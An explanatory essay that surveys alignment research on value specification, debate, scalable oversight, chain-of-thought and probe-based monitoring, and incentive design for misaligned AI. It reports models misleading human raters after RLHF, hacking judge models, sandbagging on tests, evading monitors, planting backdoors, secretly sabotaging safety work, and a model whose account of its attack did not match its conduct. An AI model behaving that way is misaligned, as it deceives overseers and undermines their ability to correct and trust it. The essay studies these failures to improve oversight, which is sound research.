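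One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by several separate values, such as honesty and helpfulness, then weighs those values against each other as far as they can, and then decides. The second stage can fail when, for example, someone must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may be unable to rank the two, even though they are not indifferent between them. A model that gives every option a single number can't represent this. Standard reward functions, which score one moment at a time, are also poorly suited to representing wishes that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise.

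They would therefore have the people affected negotiate and agree on the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant, and aim AI systems at those standards. This is a more manageable target than everything a person values, and it allows for an assistant that sometimes refuses. But a machine would still have to learn what makes an assistant good, which is as much a human value as the preferences it replaces. Großmann similarly objects that proposals to base alignment on a fair process instead of fixed values require someone to define a fair process.

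### Preferences that change, and preferences an AI changes

Most alignment methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one.

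The problem is worse if the assistant can change what Alice wants. Carroll and colleagues model this with a reward function that the AI's actions can change. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. By Bob's original standards the first exposure is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, scoring each step by his preferences at the time, will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since users click on what they like at the time.

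Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Approves any manipulation that works |
| The person's at the start | Holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
| That of the person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still reward bad influence |
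| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| The person's now, with no thought for the future | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| That of one "correct" version of the person | Someone has to choose that version |
| That of every version they could become, each of which must find the AI no worse than doing nothing | May allow only doing nothing |

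Training on human ratings resembles the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and an AI can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows a further problem with the third row. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to dislike the life if he tried it. An AI faithful to his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

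No formula in the table separates teaching from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people mostly manage to help each other without one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far an AI may shift someone's preferences, in a single step and in total, from how they would otherwise have developed. Such limits would slow down a manipulator, but they would slow down a good teacher just as much, and nobody can observe how the person's preferences would have developed without the AI.

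Conversations with AI can shift people's priorities even when nobody intends it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. In a questionnaire straight afterwards, those who talked to a model put more weight on personal goals, relative to their obligations to others, than those who read the list. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had almost disappeared by the next task.

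A shift that fades so quickly is not evidence that AI is changing people's lasting values, but it could matter to someone who makes a decision right after the conversation. Deliberate influence can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so in a five-minute chat, and the change lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect.

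### What language models have learned from text

The main reply to these difficulties is that AI systems have already learned much of what people value by reading. Text records what people regretted, excused and called a mistake as well as what they chose, so it contains many of the normative assumptions that are missing from behaviour alone. A developer still has to make the modest assumption that writers broadly mean what they write.

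Researcher Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* distinguishes between an AI that understands human values, an AI that cares about them, and a function people can use to evaluate how good any outcome is. He argues that writers at MIRI used to present that function as hard to obtain. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares compared AI to Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. GPT-4 usually does what its user means, and it judges whether an outcome is good about as well as an average person. Barnett concludes that this part of the problem is easier than MIRI had suggested, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cares whether outcomes are good.

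Later measurements largely support him on ordinary cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gave 500 short moral questions to people and to models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of three human judges 88% to 89% of the time. Human judges agreed with one another 88% of the time, though matching a majority is somewhat easier than matching one person.

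The models' reasons differed from people's more than their verdicts did. When people and models called an action wrong, they selected the principles it violated, such as harm, honesty or respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as the number of principles in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two leading models, and 0.35 between a person and a model. Machidon and colleagues see a systematic difference in moral grounds, which could lead people and models to different verdicts in new cases. However, people also differed a lot among themselves, and the 0.35 includes weaker open models. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for whistleblowing, where models judged much as people did but attributed different motives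 to the whistleblower.

Larger models come closer to human judgements, but slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The comparison was with the average pattern in 40 million human decisions. The distance D between a model's pattern and the human one shrank with the number of parameters S as

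D ∝ S^(−0.10).

Making a model ten times larger brings it about 21% closer, so halving the distance requires making it about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering came closer than expected for their size. But a closer match is not always an improvement, because the nine factors in the dilemmas include sex, social status and physical fitness, which many people would say should not decide who lives.

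When a model confuses moral value with economic value, the error can be harder to spot than a wrong verdict. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that three open models' moral ratings correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yet several models mixed up the two kinds of value. Across the test sentences, human moral ratings had almost no correlation with actual economic values (0.05), but the models' own moral and economic ratings correlated at 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 for the small model Qwen2.5 7B. An assistant with this flaw might answer most moral questions well and still misjudge a choice between doing right and making money.

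### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get them into the system's preferences, not just its picture of the world. They have no reliable way to do that even for a simple goal, and a complicated one leaves more room for error.

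Others in the discussion suggested, as a shortcut, that the system ask a language model what is good. One participant objected that "phone a random person and ask" is an equally short instruction, and that nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Another answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be built into the system and follow the system's reasoning. That is an advantage, but the model's answer would still be a proxy for what is good, and hard optimisation could exploit it.

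Yudkowsky also argued that developers should aim for properties such as corrigibility and low impact, which are not part of everyday human values, so a model's training text does not supply them. A participant replied that people do write about these ideas, which gives developers at least a rough way to point to them.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also makes a stronger claim. He accepts that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour is real and that alignment generalises naturally, much as it would in a person. Mythos 5's answers about its attack did not match its conduct, which is a reason not to rely on this view. However, later Anthropic models had lower attack rates, which suggests that developers may be able to narrow such gaps.

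Vojta Kovařík, another participant, framed the disagreement in a way that fits this evidence better. He thinks current language models do care about people's preferences, but he wants to know whether much more powerful systems will care robustly, meaning that they have no competing aims, behave well in new situations, and continue to do so under far stronger optimisation. What models have learned from text makes it much easier to tell a machine what people want in familiar situations, but it is little evidence that the machine will act accordingly when the stakes are high.

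### Instructing something far more intelligent

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by Conitzer, argues that even if a superintelligence did exactly what people told it to do, they might be unable to give it sensible instructions, because they could not imagine many of its options. Since nobody can give an example of an unimaginable option, Conitzer uses a series of invented memoirs to describe people who serve ants.

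In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears, as the ants would wish. But they never study disease, because ants have no concept of it, and an epidemic destroys the colonies. In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom. They get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them there. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards.

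Other arrangements fail in different ways. Humans who are only allowed to give information, much like the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose, can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. Humans who must never alter an ant hill fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, and never find out whether the ants would have liked to live elsewhere. In the last memoir, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant.

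Several of these outcomes are missed opportunities more than disasters caused by the helpers, and Conitzer acknowledges that people might settle for some of them. In Carlsmith's terms, people would have handled the problem without solving it. The anteater farms are worse, because the ants would have been better off without humans.

The comparison with ants may also exaggerate the gap. People have language and writing, and can learn ideas that no one had thought of a century earlier, so with help they might come to understand most of what a superintelligence could offer. Conitzer finds this fairly plausible but sees no reason to be confident of it, since people still find quantum physics hard to grasp intuitively a hundred years after they developed it.

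He calls the alignment of a true superintelligence "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require answers to all the main problems of philosophy. One of these is whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, and people could leave more to its judgement, though they might not like what it found. He thinks people might still find good enough answers with a long period of reflection and help from AI that is not yet superhuman, as computer scientists often do for NP-complete problems that they cannot solve efficiently in every case.

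Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have in mind a less extreme system, such as one that is far better than people at engineering but not at everything, or one whose reasoning people could follow with enough effort. For such systems, human concepts would still cover most of the choices that matter, and what models have learned from text would be much more useful.

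## Can people judge the work of a system that surpasses them?

Conitzer doubts that people could give sensible instructions to a system far more intelligent than they are. They might also be unable to tell whether it had done what they asked. This problem starts long before superintelligence, because developers train today's models partly on people's judgments, and those people can already miss errors when a model has more knowledge of the task than they do.

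Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that AI safety is partly a question of psychology. Training an AI on people's verdicts can fail because of the people as well as the machine learning, since people have biases, lack expert knowledge and run out of time. Judging a claim of medical malpractice, for instance, can take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Researchers need experiments on people to learn how often human judges fail and what would help them.

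An AI can exploit these weaknesses without intending to deceive anyone. If it learns only from human verdicts, it may not learn the difference between a true answer and one that people approve.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in two small language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on ratings. One model answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run tests. The judges did not know whether the output came from before or after the training.

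| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval by judges with no time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, yet people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The reading model had learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so the students stopped trying to follow it and relied on a few tests of their own. In one example, its program passed all their tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the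 original model's program.

The judges tried at least as hard as before, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models misled people far less, so the flawed reward was probably the cause. The judges might have caught more errors with more time, but much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous people who spend about a minute on each answer.

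People also judge less well when they expect the AI to be right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging with AI help, and concludes that it is hard to help someone who has seen the output of a system they know is usually, but not always, correct.

Developers can use AI models as judges instead, but models can learn to fool those too. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics and rewarded them for solutions that convinced a judge model. During training, the share of one model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A stronger judge still accepted a neat solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

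More accurate judges let fewer errors through. Wang could not determine statistically whether this depends more on the judge's own ability or on how far it lags behind the model, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. If the judge's own ability matters more, developers could improve oversight by improving the judge, even if the model improves faster.

### Debate

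Scalable oversight tries to help weak judges evaluate systems more capable than they are. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the best-studied version in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large software change while a second AI, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic objects to a single step, which relies on an outside library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the installed version differs from the documentation. A person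 can look up which version is installed without understanding the rest of the code.

Each round of debate narrows the dispute. If every round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds narrow a million-step argument to a single step. Theorists have used this idea to prove that a judge with little computing power can reach the right answer to any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory (the class PSPACE). The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

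Debate also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and Askell thought debate amplifies a judge's strengths and flaws. A good judge can follow arguments they could never have thought of, but a prejudiced judge rewards the debater who plays to the prejudice. They suspected that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, and they did not know whether people are above it.

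### Trials with human and AI judges

Early trials of debate gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and reports that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without such hidden information, it did not consistently beat asking the judge without a debate.

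In one trial, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Some people read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, in three short turns each. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Another group had a single AI adviser that argued for one answer whether or not it was right, and their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%.

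This is encouraging, but 58% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The debate group also started lower, and each of these two groups had fewer than a hundred people, so the nine-point difference in their final scores could easily be chance. Nobody had trained the debaters to win, and Irving and Askell had warned that an honest debater might beat an unpractised liar but still lose to a practised one.

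Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it, while letting the judges discuss the case added nothing. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of 101 independent judges is right about 98% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore helps only after something else, such as a debate, has made the typical judge right more often than not.

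Weaker AI judges gained less from debate than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When three copies of the same model discussed a verdict, an outvoted copy switched to the majority's verdict more often if it had started with the correct belief about the topic (26%) than if it had started with the false one (18%). In panels of different models, an outvoted model switched more often if it had started with the false belief.

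These trials used debate only to help a judge with one decision. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it in RLAIF, a form of training in which an AI supplies the feedback. A Gemini model was trained on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up through many further steps of training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because on questions where nobody has the correct answers, developers could not see accuracy falling and would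 not know when to stop training.

The result depended on a word limit. Without one, critics exploited the judge's bias toward long answers and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made it harder for a critic to explain a subtle fault. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some similar way.

### Obfuscated arguments

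An honest debater can refute a lie only by finding what is wrong with it. At OpenAI, Elizabeth Barnes ran debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how the researchers repeatedly changed the rules to stop new tricks by the dishonest side. For example, they countered deliberate ambiguity with a form of cross-examination in which an opponent can question a saved copy of an AI debater about what it meant.

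Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, and checking 500 steps raises that only to an even chance. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater answers that an opponent who knew of a mistake could point to it. Someone defending a long and correct argument would give the same answer, so the judge cannot tell the two cases apart.

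For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, which can be vastly harder to find. A dishonest debater who claims the number is prime can divide all the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may let people check arguments too long for them to follow unaided, but perhaps only arguments that are short compared with the computation used in training. If so, much expert knowledge would be out of reach, because an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident of something without being able to write out, in any reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

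Irving told 80,000 Hours that the same problem threatens other kinds of scalable oversight, including those where a model criticises its own work. Experiments may not reveal it yet, because current models stop reasoning coherently after a few turns of debate, while people can argue for hours.

### Prover-estimator debate

Some long arguments are easier to check than others. If a conclusion is wrong only when at least 100 of its 1,000 supporting steps are wrong, checking 30 random steps will expose a bad argument about 96% of the time. Prover-estimator debate, the method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, favours arguments of this sturdier kind. It works as follows:

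1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how probable each claim is.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability looks wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim, until what remains is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns rewards by correctly identifying the estimator's errors, so the estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover then cannot tell which estimate is badly wrong.

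The price is that an honest prover needs a stable argument. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that this changes the conclusion must be at most

ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is only that most of them do. Then ρ is 4. For an argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 1,000.

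Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also prove that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one whose argument is unstable. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.) If a true claim has no stable argument, the method rejects it, which is safe but makes the system less useful. The prover must also know the answer to every smaller question it raises, and people must judge the last claim correctly.

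The rewards could be too small to train on. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is split. With ρ = 4 and ten splits, that minimum is about one in four million, and the estimator's errors must be smaller still. Irving, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that researchers still have no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

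### How oversight fails as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025) tried to measure how far ahead a system can get before its overseers can no longer supervise it effectively. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They compared the models' general ability using Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, taken from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A model rated 400 points above another should win about ten out of eleven votes between them.

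| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success against an opponent 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. The estimates already include the benefit of working in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so small chances of failure add up. Success generally fell further as the gap between the overseer and the system it oversees grew.

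These numbers are rough. Engels and colleagues calculated them from curves fitted to the results of games between models that are now old, and the models were playing parts, not really trying to escape. Encouragingly, overseers gained more from extra general ability than their opponents did in every game except backdoor code. Opponents gained more there, mainly because stronger models were better at writing a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better. Developers could therefore try to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

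### Reading a model's reasoning

A judge who sees only a finished answer has to guess how the model reached it. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and a reader may see that the model took a shortcut or expressed doubt about its conclusion. Noticing this can take much less expertise than checking the answer. For example, someone who can't follow a proof can still understand the model's remark that the grader probably won't check a certain step.

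A model's written reasoning helps only if the model needs to write it down and writes down what it is doing. Anthropic notes in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* that models may systematically misrepresent their reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reports that leading models solve more and more hard problems with no visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. OpenAI researchers (Wang and others, November 2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that continues, developers will gradually lose this aid by making better models. Some recent models are also better at evading monitors.

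UK AISI does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet, so developers have good reason to preserve it. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could ruin it, because the reasoning would become another proxy. A model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning, just as the models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues learned to write convincing arguments.

### Reading a model's internals

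Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a network directly. Anthropic considers this promising because the activity reflects the model's actual reasoning and is hard for the model to control. A common tool is the probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a property, such as dishonesty, from internal activity.

Probes have worked very well on models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. In one study, a model was trained to write flawed programs whenever it saw a secret trigger, and a probe scored 99.3% at picking out those programs, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, whose misleading answers had come from ordinary training, and it did little better than guessing. Success on artificial examples is therefore little evidence that probes will work on natural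 ones. Perhaps a model that plants a flaw on purpose has to represent that flaw internally, while one that has merely picked up a convincing style does not represent its answer as wrong.

Researchers have recently become more hopeful about understanding the network's parts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the standard view that single neurons, the network's basic computing units, mix unrelated concepts and are therefore hard to interpret. It estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) similarly reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

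This could make it much easier to label what each neuron does. But Yampolskiy's complaint that researchers can't predict the whole network's behavior from its parts still applies. Labeling 90% of the neurons in a million-neuron network would also leave 100,000 without a clear label.

A judge mainly needs to know whether the model believes what it is telling them. Anthropic describes the hope that honest answers share a recognisable pattern inside the model, so that people could check its honesty without knowing the right answer. This might help against obfuscated arguments, since a debater who uses one may know that the conclusion is false without knowing where the flaw is. Researchers have found patterns that distinguish true statements from false ones in language models, but they don't yet know how well these patterns work in a model that has learned to give untrue answers.

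### Judging where nobody knows the answer

Researchers can measure how well these methods work only on questions whose answers they know, but people need the methods most when nobody knows the answer. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judges can't, then testing whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. If it doesn't carry over between, say, law and physics, researchers have little reason to trust it on the new kinds of argument that a very capable AI might produce.

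Some researchers hope to find or train "superjudges". Their model is Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Some of the skill could be taught, since brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later.

Nobody has yet shown that superjudges exist, but the debate trial offers a modest clue. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of judgements were that confident. Relying on confidence is risky, however, because a model can learn to produce it in readers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained.

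Developers could also accept that the judges are weak and rely on how models generalise. They could train a model only on tasks people can mark correctly, and hope it applies the same standards to harder ones. Or they could let a weak model supervise a strong one, as in an experiment where GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, and hope the strong model learns the intended task instead of copying the weak one's mistakes. Anthropic lists both as open research problems.

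When judges cannot settle a question, Irving and Askell would have the system do nothing drastic while people deliberate and gather more evidence. They believe a safe way to wait usually exists for decisions that affect the long term, though a driver whose brakes have failed has no time to wait. The system or its judges would first have to notice that they cannot settle the question, and a judge who is completely confident in a wrong answer has no reason to wait.

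## What must be known about strategic behaviour?

Debate helps a judge only if each AI gains more from exposing its opponent's errors than from ignoring them. What an AI gains depends partly on how its opponent behaves, so this is a question for game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Similar questions arise between a person and an AI, between AIs that work for different owners, among the people an AI is supposed to serve, and among the companies that build AI.

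### Hiring an agent

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests and knowledge differ from the principal's. For example, an employer can't watch a salesperson all day and may not know how hard it is to sell in a particular town. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function developers give an AI to the contract an employer gives a worker.

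An ideal contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation and courts can't verify everything that matters. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits exceptions the buyer and seller probably intended, such as a hurricane destroying the crop or the peas arriving rotten. Reward functions have similar gaps. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

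Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to fill gaps in the same way. This looks easier now that language models have learned much about law and custom from text, though their behaviour may not always reflect it.

Economists have also found contracts that work well when the agent knows more than the principal. If the agent can afford it and doesn't mind risk, the principal can sell the project to the agent for a fixed sum. The agent then keeps all the profit, so it has a strong incentive to run the project well. This is little help with AI, because an owner who sold a project to an AI would also give up control of it.

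Developers try to give an AI its interests, whereas a worker has interests before being hired. In principle, then, an AI's interests need not conflict with people's. But when its rewards differ from what people value, each side can do better by its own standard at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if this is the only conflict, and "strongly strategic" if the system might also rewrite its rewards, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

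### When an AI can hide what it can do

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies how to set rules so that participants who pursue their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to an AI whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. The paper starts from the fact that an AI can hide an ability during a test (known as sandbagging) but can't demonstrate one it lacks.

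Suppose developers test a model and then decide how much freedom to give it. If more capable models are also better aligned, developers will give the most freedom to the models with the best results, so no model has a reason to hide its ability. Bergemann and colleagues prove that developers can then do as well as if they had known the model's ability and alignment from the start. If more capable models are worse aligned, developers will want to restrict the models with the best results, which gives those models a reason to do badly. Testing then doesn't help developers decide how much freedom to give, and the best they can do is give every model the same permissions.

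Companies already use such tests to help decide how widely to release a model. Whether this practice is sound therefore depends on whether alignment improves with capability, and the evidence from recent models is mixed.

The same paper includes a more hopeful result about weak supervisors. A weak monitor, which may be biased, chooses how to reward a stronger AI from options that people have designed. With the right options, the monitor always does best by choosing rewards that lead the stronger AI to do exactly what people want. But the proof assumes that the monitor can see how the stronger AI is misaligned, for instance by reading its reasoning, and UK AISI's tests suggest that this is getting harder.

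All these results come from a very simple model, in which actions are numbers and the AI should match its action to the state of the world. They also assume that an AI cares about any rewards people attach to its actions, whatever else it wants. A system that has learned a goal unrelated to its rewards might not care about them. Researchers would need to know what a particular AI responds to before they could design incentives for it.

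### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

People might offer an AI that is already misaligned something it wants in return for its help. *Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns an AI that secretly works against its developers but is too weak to take over. The AI also expects a successor with different goals to replace it soon, so it has few good alternatives to a deal.

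The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security flaws it knows about. Most of the money would stay invested until people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

Suppose people promise to pay an AI if it gives up any attempt to take control, and the AI values complete control of the future at 100 and the payment at 5. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success, refusing the deal is worth 1, so the AI should accept if it thinks people are more than 20% likely to pay. If the chance of success is 4%, it should accept only if it thinks payment is more than 80% likely. Above 5%, even a guaranteed payment of 5 isn't enough, and people would have to offer far more or make the deal while the AI is still weak.

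Redwood Research's proposal draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who gave three reasons why rational opponents fight even when a settlement would leave both better off. They may hide information from each other, they may be fighting over something they can't divide, or they may be unable to commit to an agreement. The proposal treats the inability to commit as the main obstacle. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't sue a company that breaks its word. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because it may reveal its misalignment and then, by default, remember nothing of the conversation.

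Developers routinely test models in fictional situations, which makes the developers' own promises harder to believe. A model that has learned this might reasonably suspect that an offer of payment is another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes rules that would let a model recognise when a company is making a sincere offer. But according to Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, any such policy must still let people tell AIs falsehoods when that is very important for preventing a catastrophe. That exception preserves many useful tests, but it also means a model has to work out whether a particular offer falls under it.

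*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that human credibility is only one of several problems with making such deals. An AI's promises are also hard to check, especially a promise not to attempt a takeover later. A company has no authority to promise an AI a share of humanity's future. If AI improves very fast, deals may go from unnecessary to unworkable in almost no time. The post therefore favours buying things that people can check immediately, such as evidence of misalignment, and paying for them soon.

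*Xodarap's Shortform* describes a programme that offered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI a cash bounty for reporting their own misalignment. Each model received the offer five times and declined every time, reporting that it was aligned. The models may have been right, but they may also have doubted the offer or had no lasting goals that money could serve. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers disagree about how coherent AI goals are, if at all. A more informative experiment would make the same offer to models that another team had secretly trained to pursue a hidden goal.

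### Faithful AIs that leave their owners worse off

Even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, AIs could still harm one another's owners. Suppose two companies fish in the same lake, and each uses an AI that maximises the company's profit to decide whether to fish lightly or heavily. The first number in each cell is company A's profit and the second is company B's.

| | B fishes lightly | B fishes heavily |
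|---|---|---|
| **A fishes lightly** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fishes heavily** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B fishes lightly, A earns 5 by fishing heavily and only 3 by fishing lightly. If B fishes heavily, A earns 1 by fishing heavily and nothing by fishing lightly. A's AI therefore fishes heavily whatever B does, and so does B's AI, for the same reason. Each owner earns 1, although both could have earned 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither AI has disobeyed or made a mistake, so making them more faithful to their owners wouldn't help.

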